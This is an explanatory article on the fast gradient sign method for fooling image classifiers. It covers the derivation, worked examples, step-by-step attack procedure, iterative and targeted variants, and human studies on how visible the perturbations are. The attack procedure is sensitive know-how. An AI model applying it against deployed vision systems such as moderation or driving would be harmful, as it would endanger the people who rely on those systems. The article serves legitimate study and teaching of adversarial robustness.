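# The Fast Gradient Sign Method and Whether Invisible Perturbations Fool Image Classifiers

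## Image classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a way to change a digital image so that an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, mislabels it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as a quick way to produce such images. The method changes every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, whichever raises the classifier's error. The picture can still look the same to a person.

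Researchers call such images adversarial examples. They are a security problem for any system that relies on a classifier, such as a self-driving car. They also show that a program can label ordinary photographs about as accurately as people do, yet mistake a bus for an ostrich after a change nobody can see. This raises the question of whether classifiers recognise things in anything like the way people do.

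### Images as lists of numbers

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. In a grey-scale image each pixel has one number, its brightness, so a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels becomes 784 numbers. A colour pixel has three, for red, green and blue, so a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Image files usually store each number in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1.

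Most experiments on adversarial examples use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST holds grey-scale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, also in ten classes. ImageNet is much larger. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a network with 60 million adjustable numbers on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. This network, later known as AlexNet, was among the first that researchers fooled with changes too small to see.

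### From pixels to a label

A neural network passes the list of pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of numbers (the weights), adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple non-linear function; a common one, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The last layer gives one score per class. The softmax function then turns these scores, the logits, into positive numbers that add up to 1:

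$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score for class $i$ and $p_i$ the probability the network assigns to it. Suppose a network knows three classes and scores a photograph of a cat at 3 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "ostrich". The softmax probabilities are then about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, and the label is "cat". Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, a classifier built this way spreads its whole belief over the classes it has, even when the picture belongs to none of them.

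The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. For the cat above, the loss is −ln 0.71, or about 0.34. If the probability of "cat" fell to 0.10, the loss would rise to 2.3.

### Two gradients

A gradient is a list of slopes, each giving the rate at which the loss changes when one number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Training and attacking both use gradients of the same loss, but training adjusts the model's weights while an attack adjusts the image's pixels.

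During training, a program computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of images. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels instead. It uses the slopes of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which together are called the input gradient. For the colour photograph above, the input gradient has 150,528 entries. Shifting the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss makes the network more wrong about that picture.

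A linear classifier might compute the score 0.5x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.1x₃ from three pixels. The slopes of the score are the weights, so raising the second pixel by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.02, whatever the values of the other two pixels. In a deep network the slopes differ from picture to picture, and backpropagation finds them by applying the chain rule of calculus from the loss back through the layers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) gives the formula for a network with a single hidden layer. The slope for one pixel is a sum over the hidden units, multiplied by the slope of the output function. Each unit's term in the sum is the weight from the pixel to the unit, times the unit's own slope, times the weight from the unit to the output. Training already requires most of this arithmetic, so anyone who can train a network can get its input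 gradient with little extra computation.

### Measuring the size of a change

The perturbation is the change that an attacker adds, pixel by pixel, to the original image. Without a limit on its size, an attack would prove nothing, since the attacker could swap in a different photograph. Setting that limit requires a norm, which is a mathematical measure of size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the two norms that matter most here. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the perturbation, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

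Suppose an image has three pixels with values 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80, and an attacker changes them to 0.53, 0.16 and 0.80. The perturbation is (0.03, −0.04, 0).

- Its L-infinity norm is 0.04, the size of the biggest change.
- Its L2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.

The L-infinity and L2 norms can give very different measures of the same change to a real image. Adding 0.01 to all 150,528 values of a colour photograph gives an L-infinity norm of 0.01 but an L2 norm of about 3.9. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 under both. The single-value change is therefore a hundred times larger by L-infinity, while the faint change across the whole picture is nearly four times larger by L2. FGSM works within an L-infinity limit, which caps how much each pixel value can change but not how many values change. Carlini and Wagner caution that no such distance measure matches human perception perfectly.

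Epsilon (ε) is the largest change allowed under the chosen norm, and its value depends on the pixel scale. Dividing by 255 converts a value from the 255-level scale to the 0 to 1 scale, so an ε of 8 levels is 8/255, or about 0.031. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) cites ImageNet results for ε between 2 and 32. Those values are in levels and correspond to about 0.008 to 0.125 on the 0 to 1 scale. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25 on MNIST, which is about 64 levels, or a quarter of the way from black to white.

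Some networks rescale their inputs to yet another range, which makes ε easy to misread. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked GoogLeNet, a network for ImageNet photographs, with ε = 0.007. On a 0 to 1 scale that would be nearly 2 levels, but they explain that it equals the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers, which makes it 1 level. The software library *Foolbox* (2017) deals with this by dividing every value by the width of the allowed range before it computes a distance.

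One level is also the smallest change an 8-bit file can hold. Carlini and Wagner made the ImageNet network Inception v3 misclassify images with changes this small, by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong, even though its correct label stays the same. A classifier that mislabels an accidentally blurred photo has made an ordinary error, because nobody set out to cause it. If someone adds strokes to a 3 until everyone reads it as an 8, a classifier that answers "8" has made no mistake. In the typical case for images, according to the attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, the perturbation may be too small for a person to observe, and people still put the picture in its original class.

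A targeted attack tries to make the classifier output a particular wrong label, such as "ostrich". An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, which makes it easier but sometimes less impressive. For example, ImageNet contains many dog breeds, and an untargeted attack may only make the classifier mistake one breed for another.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model, including its weights, and computes the perturbation from its gradients. This assumes generous access, mainly, according to NIST, to test a system against the worst case. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on another model and tries it on the target. The other model can be a substitute built for the attack. Biggio and colleagues describe an attacker who collects similar data, asks the target system to label it, trains a surrogate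 on those labels, and attacks the surrogate.

### The discovery in image networks

People fooled learned filters long before they fooled deep networks, and NIST traces adversarial examples against linear spam filters to 2004. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues used gradient descent to alter handwritten digits and malicious PDF files until support vector machines (an older family of classifiers) and small neural networks misclassified them. *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli's history of the field, claims that this work produced the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear classifiers. NIST credits Biggio and colleagues and a group centred on Google with finding the gradient-based approach independently that same year. Biggio and colleagues limited the size of a change mainly because changes take an attacker effort, and they were not concerned with whether a person could see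 the change.

It was central to the other paper. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who also gave adversarial examples their name, looked for the smallest perturbation that would make a network give a label of their choosing. Write x for the image, r for the perturbation and t for the wrong label they wanted. The task is then:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that the network labels } x + r \text{ as } t, \text{ and } x + r \in [0,1]^n$$

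The last condition is the "box": every one of the n pixel values has to stay between 0 and 1, so that the result is still an image. Solving this exactly is very hard for a deep network, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with an easier problem:

$$\text{minimise } c\,\|r\| + \text{loss}(x + r,\, t), \quad \text{with } x + r \in [0,1]^n$$

Here the loss uses t as the correct label, so lowering the loss moves the network's prediction towards t. The constant c sets how heavily the search penalises changes to the image. If c is too high, the image changes too little to alter the label. If c is too low, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary.

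They solved the easier problem with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine that takes many steps and uses recent gradients to estimate how the surface curves. Each step needs at least one forward and one backward pass through the network. Carlini and Wagner explain that the whole search must be repeated with different values of c to find the one that gives the closest adversarial example. This process produces only one altered image, and its perturbation may not be the smallest possible because a deep network's loss is not shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point.

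The search still succeeded. Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly and produced versions that it labelled "ostrich". They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value (the L2 norm of the change divided by the square root of n, where n is the number of pixel values, 784 for an MNIST digit). For the AlexNet images it averaged 0.006508 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 1.7 levels out of 255. Goodfellow and colleagues later described the differences as indistinguishable to the human eye. Szegedy and colleagues ran no experiment with viewers, so this was a judgement from looking at the pictures, but it is unsurprising given an average distortion of under two levels.

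The adversarial images also often fooled networks that had not been used to make them. Szegedy and colleagues tested adversarial digits on networks with different numbers of layers and units, and on networks trained on a separate portion of the MNIST training images. The effect was considerably weaker across training sets, but the adversarial digits still caused more errors than random noise of the same size. Separately trained networks must therefore share some of the weaknesses that make the perturbations work, so accidental flaws unique to each network can't fully explain the result.

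The finding also conflicted with a belief then gaining ground in computer vision. Akhtar and Mian recall that researchers were coming to treat the internal features of deep networks as a space in which distance approximates perceived difference, so that two images close together there would look alike to a person. But the finding showed that a network could put two images that looked the same in unrelated classes. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that classifiers with excellent test scores had not learned the concepts that determine the correct label, and compared them to a "Potemkin village" that holds up only on naturally occurring data.

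Szegedy and colleagues had also found that training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images helped a network somewhat. Doing this on a large scale, with fresh adversarial examples throughout training, was impractical because each image required an L-BFGS search. There was also no accepted explanation for adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues speculated that they sit in pockets so improbable that a test set never contains one, even though such pockets lie close to almost every image in it. The extreme non-linearity of deep networks was another suspected cause, perhaps together with too little regularisation (the techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely). Goodfellow and colleagues still called the cause a mystery when they took up both problems a year later.

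## How the fast gradient sign method works

Szegedy and colleagues had used L-BFGS to search for the smallest change to an image that would produce a wrong label chosen in advance. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced this search with a formula that needs the input gradient only once. With FGSM, the attacker fixes the size of the change and looks for the change of that size that raises the loss most. This is hard to find for a deep network, but easy if the attacker treats the loss near the original image as a linear function of the pixel values.

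### Deriving the formula

Write x for the image, y for its correct label, θ for the network's weights and J(θ, x, y) for the loss. The perturbation η has one entry, $\eta_i$, for each pixel value. The slope of the loss for that pixel value is $g_i$, so the list of all the $g_i$ is the input gradient, $\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$. If η is small, then

$$J(\theta, x+\eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\eta_i$$

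The sum multiplies each pixel's change by that pixel's slope and adds up the results. It doesn't account for the slopes shifting as the image changes. The other term on the right is the loss on the original image, which the attacker can't alter, so the attacker tries to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every $\eta_i$ between −ε and ε.

Each pixel value has its own term in the sum and its own limit, so the attacker can deal with the pixel values one at a time. If $g_i$ is positive, raising the pixel raises the loss, and the best choice is to raise it by the full ε. If $g_i$ is negative, the best choice is to lower it by the full ε. Either way the term adds ε times the absolute value of $g_i$. Written for all pixels at once, the answer is

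$$\eta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where the sign function turns positive numbers into 1, negative numbers into −1 and leaves zero as zero. The predicted rise in the loss is $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$.

A pixel with a slope of 5 therefore moves exactly as far as a pixel with a slope of 0.001. An L-infinity limit applies to each pixel separately, so moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far another can move.

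Under an L2 limit all the pixels would share one budget. A large change to one of them would leave less for the rest, so it would pay to spend more on the pixels with steep slopes. The best perturbation then has the same direction as the gradient itself:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \cdot \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

The sign in FGSM comes from the choice of norm. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) derives the direction of a gradient attack for a family of norms, and the signed gradient is the L-infinity case.

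Two published descriptions of the derivation contain small errors that can confuse readers. Goodfellow and colleagues write that they linearise the loss around the current value of θ, the model's weights, although the attack changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018), which documents a widely used collection of attack programs, correctly says the loss is linearised around the data point, but its printed formula omits the sign function. Without that function, the step would be proportional to the gradient, and ε would no longer be the largest change to any pixel.

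### A worked example

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier to try the formula on. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a score $z$, and converts the score into the probability of class 1 with $1/(1+e^{-z})$. A positive score gives a probability above one half, so the classifier predicts class 1.

Suppose an image has four pixel values, all 0.5, and the weights are 2, −1, 3 and −2, with no added constant. The correct class is 1. The score is 1.0 − 0.5 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 1.0, which gives a probability of 0.73 and a loss of −ln 0.73, or 0.31. For this classifier the slope of the loss for each pixel is the weight times (0.73 − 1), or −0.27 times the weight. With ε = 0.15, FGSM makes these changes:

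| Pixel | Weight | Original value | Slope of the loss | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | −0.54 | −0.15 | 0.35 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | +0.15 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | −0.81 | −0.15 | 0.35 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.54 | +0.15 | 0.65 |

Each of the four changes lowers the score, and together they lower it by 0.15 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 1.2, from 1.0 to −0.2. The probability of class 1 falls to 0.45, so the classifier predicts class 0.

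There are 16 ways to move four pixels up or down by 0.15, and this is the only one that changes the predicted class. Random noise of the same size would therefore fail 15 times out of 16. The next best perturbation differs only in the second pixel, which has the smallest weight. It lowers the score by 0.9, and the classifier still predicts class 1, with a probability of 0.52.

A step proportional to the gradient also lowers the score less than FGSM does if it must respect the same L-infinity limit. Scaled so that its largest entry is 0.15, it changes the pixels by −0.10, 0.05, −0.15 and 0.10, and the score again falls by only 0.9. The gradient step does better under an L2 limit. The FGSM perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.30, and a gradient step of that length would lower the score by 1.27, slightly more than FGSM's 1.2. However, it would change the third pixel by 0.21, which exceeds the L-infinity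 limit of 0.15.

An ε of 0.15 is a large change, about 38 levels out of 255. The attacker can't use a much smaller ε, because with these weights any ε below 1/8 leaves the score positive. A photograph has many thousands of terms in the sum instead of four, so far smaller changes can add up to the same drop.

### When the formula is exact

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that for logistic regression, the FGSM perturbation is the most damaging one within the limit. The score is a linear function of the pixels, so its slopes stay the same however far the image moves, and the loss always rises when the score moves away from the correct class. The linear estimate of the loss is still inaccurate, but this doesn't change which perturbation is most damaging. In the example, the loss rises from 0.31 to 0.80, while the linear estimate is 0.64.

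They tested this case on handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST. Their logistic regression model misclassified 1.6% of the original digits and, with ε = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, 99% of the altered ones. Because the weights are the same for every image, the attacker needs only one pattern of pluses and minuses for the whole collection. Adding it pushes a 3 towards "7", and subtracting it pushes a 7 towards "3". The pattern doesn't look like the strokes that distinguish the two digits, and the researchers note that a person would not readily connect it with 3s and 7s.

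With three or more classes, the formula is an approximation even for a classifier without hidden layers. The loss then depends on several scores, each with its own weights, and usually no single perturbation is the worst for all of them.

In a deep network, the slope of the loss can also jump partway through the step, because a ReLU unit starts to respond once its input becomes positive. Suppose that, in the direction FGSM picks, the loss rises by 1 per unit of distance for the first 0.05 and then, because a unit has switched on, falls by 3 per unit. A step of 0.05 raises the loss by 0.05, but a step of 0.10 lowers it by 0.10 and makes the network more confident in the correct answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning Phases of Matter* (2019), which applies these attacks to classifiers used in physics, also warns that FGSM may work well with a small step and poorly with a large one.

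Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, saw signs of this in image networks. As they allowed larger perturbations, the successful ones looked less like the gradient at the original image, and some pointed partly against it. A one-step attack can therefore miss adversarial examples well within its limit. FGSM assumes that common networks are close enough to linear for a crude approximation to seriously reduce their accuracy anyway.

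### The procedure

An attacker who has the network carries out the attack as follows, with pixel values on the 0 to 1 scale:

1. Feed the image through the network to get a probability for each class.
2. Compute the loss from the probability of the correct class.
3. Run backpropagation from the loss down to the pixels, with the weights fixed, to get the input gradient.
4. Replace every entry of the gradient with its sign.
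5. Multiply the signs by ε.
6. Add the result to the image.
7. Clip the values: set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.
8. Round each value to the nearest of the 256 levels, so that an ordinary image file can hold it.

The first six steps carry out the formula. The attack takes one forward pass and one backward pass, no more computation than a single step of an L-BFGS search. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, call it the "fast" method for this reason. They also stress that the attack isn't guaranteed to succeed. It always produces an altered image, but the network may still label that image correctly.

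Clipping matters most for images with many pixels at the minimum or maximum value. The background pixels of an MNIST digit are 0, so clipping keeps them at 0 wherever the gradient is negative. The formula in the 2014 paper has no clipping step, and Papernot and colleagues offer it as an option in their software. For logistic regression, the clipped perturbation still increases the loss as much as possible, because each pixel moves as far in the harmful direction as the limits allow.

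Rounding can undo the attack when ε is very small. Suppose a pixel has the value 120 on the 0 to 255 scale. With an ε of 0.4 levels, the attack changes it to 120.4 or 119.6, and both round back to 120. The same happens at every other pixel, so the saved file is identical to the original. With an ε of 0.7 levels, the pixel becomes 120.7 or 119.3 and rounds to 121 or 119, which is a full level from the original value and more than ε allows. Rounding therefore limits changes to whole levels.

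Rounding has little effect on larger steps. Carlini and Wagner found that it rarely changes the success rate of FGSM at ε = 0.1, or about 26 levels. Their own attacks make much smaller changes, and rounding sometimes spoiled them. When it did, they searched nearby whole-number images for one that still worked. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) treats the gap between computed and storable images as a problem in its own right, because an attack that succeeds on real-valued pixels can fail once someone saves the result as an actual picture. Researchers who report a success rate should therefore say whether they rounded first.

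### What the 2014 paper found

In the best-known result, GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007 on the network's own input scale, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues also show the pattern of signs on its own, which looks like coloured static. GoogLeNet labelled the pattern "nematode", a kind of worm, with only 8.2% confidence, so the gibbon label arises only when the pattern is combined with the panda.

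The image has since become the standard illustration of the subject. TensorFlow's programming tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM* opens with it, and *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints it.

Accounts differ on how large the change was. The 2014 paper's account of ε implies a change of one level, which would survive in an image file. But Goodfellow later explained in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that he and his colleagues had altered the network's 32-bit inputs, and that the change was too small to affect the 8-bit version of the image used for publication. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote, likewise puts the change below 1/255 of the pixel range and adds that a standard image file can't store it. If the later accounts are right, the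 two pandas in the figure become identical when saved in 8 bits, and a network would presumably classify the printed "gibbon" as a panda. Comparing the printed images therefore wouldn't test whether people can see the perturbation.

The evidence that FGSM works in general comes from attacks on whole test sets. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked several kinds of classifier, the simplest of which was a shallow softmax classifier with no hidden layers. Most of the others were maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. Before the attack, a network of this type misclassified about 1% of MNIST test digits.

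| Classifier | Images | ε | Error under attack | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
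| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

For MNIST, ε is measured on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, though people can still read the altered digits. The researchers argue that a classifier should be able to handle a change of this size because MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, with each pixel recording "ink" or "no ink".

The CIFAR-10 figure uses a different scale. The researchers attacked preprocessed images whose values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation. It is not a tenth of the range from black to white, and multiplying it by 255 does not convert it to levels. This table is therefore not a sound basis for ranking the CIFAR-10 network against the MNIST networks.

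Three of the rows test classifiers that might have resisted the attack. Averaging twelve separately trained networks hardly helped, though it should have if adversarial examples exploit the quirks of a single network. An attack on the average of all twelve produced an error rate of 91.1%, and an attack computed on only one member still produced 87.9%. The generative model, a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, learns what digits look like as well as how to label them. It got 0.88% of clean digits wrong and 97.5% of altered ones.

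The radial basis function network's units respond only to images close to a stored template, and its confidence drops sharply on other images. It still misclassified more than half of the altered digits, but its mean confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. A system that acted only on confident answers would have ignored nearly all of these errors. However, such networks generalise poorly, and the researchers could not train deeper ones well.

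Results on large photographs are less extreme. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, report that FGSM gives an error rate of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for ε between 2 and 32 levels, and that it usually succeeds less often than slower methods such as L-BFGS. The error rate varies surprisingly little, given that the largest ε is sixteen times the smallest. In their companion paper on the physical world, Kurakin and colleagues measured the accuracy of Inception v3 on all 50,000 validation images and found the same plateau. The smallest steps halved accuracy, which then barely changed until ε reached 32. It fell towards zero only as ε approached 128, where the noise makes the pictures unrecognisable to people as well. Making a single step longer helps the attacker little, as one would expect if the slopes at the original image are a poor guide to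 the loss further away.

### Choosing the wrong label

FGSM as described so far is untargeted. To aim at a particular label t, the attacker computes the loss as though t were correct and takes a step that lowers it:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

Unlike the untargeted version, the targeted attack uses the target label in the loss and a minus sign in front of ε. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the untargeted attack as "undoing training" because it raises the loss that training lowered. The targeted attack is more like a training step on a false label, except that it adjusts the pixels instead of the weights.

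With only two classes, untargeted and targeted attacks coincide, because moving away from one class means moving towards the other. With more classes they can differ a great deal. The earlier network gave a cat photograph probabilities of 0.71 for "cat", 0.26 for "dog" and 0.04 for "ostrich". With softmax and cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to each class's score is the probability of that class, minus 1 if it is the class treated as correct. An untargeted attack raises the loss for "cat", which pushes the cat score down with a weight of 0.29, the dog score up with a weight of 0.26 and the ostrich score up with a weight of 0.04. Nearly all the upward push goes to the class that was already the runner-up, which explains why untargeted attacks on ImageNet so often turn one breed of dog into another. A targeted attack that lowers the loss for "ostrich" pushes the ostrich score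 up with a weight of 0.96 and both other scores down.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest choosing the target class t either at random or as the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the image. This least likely class is usually quite unlike the true one, so a successful attack causes a more serious mistake, such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane.

### Taking many small steps

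Because the slopes can change as the pixels change, Kurakin and colleagues introduced the basic iterative method, which recomputes them at each step. It repeats FGSM with a small step size α and, after each step, clips every pixel to within ε of its original value. They moved each pixel by one level at a time. For ε = 16 levels they took 20 steps, four more than a pixel needs to reach the edge of its allowed range, which requires computing 20 gradients instead of the one FGSM needs.

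Mądry and colleagues recognised this as a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard optimisation method, and gave it the name that most later work uses. One step of the untargeted attack is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here t counts the steps, $x^t$ is the image after t steps, and S is the set of allowed perturbations. Π is projection, which moves a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. Under an L-infinity limit, this means clipping each value to between $x_i - \varepsilon$ and $x_i + \varepsilon$, and then to the valid pixel range. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01. Three upward steps take it to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, but the projection returns it to 0.53. If the slope has changed sign by then, the next step takes the pixel back down to 0.52.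 FGSM cannot make this correction because it takes only one step. PGD reduces to FGSM when it takes a single step from the original image with α equal to ε.

For a targeted attack the attacker again replaces y with t and the plus sign with a minus. Kurakin and colleagues compared several versions on an Inception v3 network with standard training, which labelled about 78% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. The share it still labelled correctly under attack was:

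| Attack | ε = 2 levels | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Many steps away from the correct class | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

A single step of 16 levels left accuracy slightly higher than a single step of 8 levels. Repeating the step without a target reduced accuracy surprisingly little. Only many steps with a distant target brought accuracy close to zero. They did so at 8 levels, where a single step left more than a quarter of the photographs correctly labelled.

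Even an attack that takes many steps might end at a local peak, where every small move lowers the loss although another image within the limit has a higher loss. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on sample images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from 100,000 random points within ε of each image. The runs ended at peaks that lay far apart, but the loss at those peaks was similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers took this as a sign that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD, but conceded that there could be an isolated higher peak that none of the runs had found.

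## What it means for a change to be invisible to people

Kurakin and colleagues' many-step attack needed a change of only 8 levels out of 255 to make Inception v3 mislabel almost every ImageNet photograph. Early researchers judged whether a person would notice such changes by looking at the pictures. Harding, Rajivan and colleagues, in *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, objected that no experiments supported claims that people are insensitive to these changes. Several groups have now tested invisibility in experiments, but they have used the word for different things.

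### Three claims and how to test them

In the strictest sense, a change to an image is invisible if viewers who compare the original and the altered version can't tell them apart better than chance. An experimenter can test this by showing both images side by side, in random order, and requiring viewers to choose the altered one. Viewers who see no difference will be right about half the time.

A change is label-preserving if people give the altered image the same label as the original, whether or not they can see the change. To test this, an experimenter shows people one image at a time and asks what is in it. Some of the images must be unaltered so that the experimenter can measure how often people mislabel ordinary pictures.

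An attacker who wants to get a picture past a human moderator needs it not to look suspicious, and the moderator has no original to compare it with. A tampering test measures this by showing viewers single images, some altered and some not, and asking them to judge whether each was altered. The share of altered images they flag has to be compared with the share of clean images they flag. If both are 30%, viewers are not telling the two apart. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for such studies, has each participant rate 50 real and 50 altered photographs on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". The photographs are selected at random, so participants may never see both versions of a picture.

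If a viewer can't tell two images apart, the other two claims follow, because the viewer has no basis for labelling one differently or trusting it less. Otherwise, one claim can be true while another is false. Liu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, describe attacks that add glasses to a face or turn a blue umbrella red. Anyone would see the difference next to the original, yet the altered picture looks ordinary on its own. Replacing a photograph of a cat with an untouched photograph of a dog arouses no suspicion either, but it changes the label a viewer would give.

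Researchers have sometimes treated evidence that people label an altered image correctly as evidence that they can't see the alteration. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) alters only a few pixels of a digit but can alter them a great deal. Its inventors concluded that people "cannot perceive the perturbation". Zhou and Firestone (2019) point out in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that this conclusion rested on people giving the altered digits their original labels. Those responses are evidence only that people could still recognize the digits. When Harding and colleagues showed people JSMA digits next to the originals and asked how similar they looked, the ratings fell as the total change grew. People could see the change and still usually read the digit correctly.

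### Small changes to photographs

The strict claim is strongest when the pixels of a large photograph change by only one or two levels. Liu and colleagues had 60 observers rate 10,586 pairs of original and altered photographs, each 512 pixels square. Observers first had five seconds to say whether they could see a difference. Most of the perturbations they found hardly perceptible came from Carlini and Wagner's attack and from FGSM, mainly at ε = 0.005 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about one level. The original was always on the left, so the study did not test whether people could pick out the altered image.

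A user study in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) comes closer to such a test, though it used a different attack, designed to stop image generators from copying a person's face. For each ε, 26 volunteers saw 30 pairs of face photographs and said which image was altered or that both were the same. The researchers concluded that viewers performed at chance when ε was 4 levels. At 8 levels, viewers were right 60.8% of the time. However, the two images always differed, so "the same" was never correct. Viewers who chose it when unsure would score badly even if they could have picked the altered image when forced to choose.

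Tampering tests give less consistent results. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tested 330 people recruited online on photographs of birds, 224 pixels square. They did poorly on the smallest changes but identified most altered images at 4 levels and over 80% at 8 levels. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) attacks models that take both images and text. In its test, viewers flagged only 27.4% of altered images at 8 levels and 42% at 16.

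The studies used different attacks and photographs, and they gave viewers different amounts of help. In the bird study, participants first saw examples of clean and altered images. They then judged 50 test images, made up of one clean and four altered versions of each of ten photographs, so they could compare a picture with versions they had just seen. That is easier than judging a picture on its own, so 80% is probably too high an estimate of how often a moderator would notice a change of 8 levels.

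In the bird study, a change of one level, which is below the range that people detect well, reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 network on this collection from 73.72% to 0.15%. The researchers argue that such small perturbations are more dangerous than those of 8 levels, because a human operator has a good chance of spotting the larger ones.

### Eight levels on a small image

An ε of 8/255 is the usual limit in experiments on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide. None of the viewers in these studies saw CIFAR images, and results from large photographs don't easily apply to them. On the monitors that Liu and colleagues used, a CIFAR picture at its actual size would be about 7 millimetres wide, too small for anyone to see much detail. If the picture is enlarged to 512 pixels wide, each original pixel becomes a block 16 pixels wide, and the perturbation becomes a coarse pattern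 of coloured squares that is probably much easier to see. Anyone who claims that 8/255 is invisible on CIFAR-10 therefore needs to state the size of the picture on the screen and the viewer's distance from it.

These details matter less to whether the change preserves the label. The change moves each value by about 3% of the range, which would rarely make a recognisable truck look like anything else, though this too is a judgement rather than the result of a viewing experiment.

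### A visible change to a digit

An ε of 0.25 fails the strict test of invisibility on an MNIST digit because it visibly mottles the black background. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that people read such digits "without difficulty", but reported no experiment to support this.

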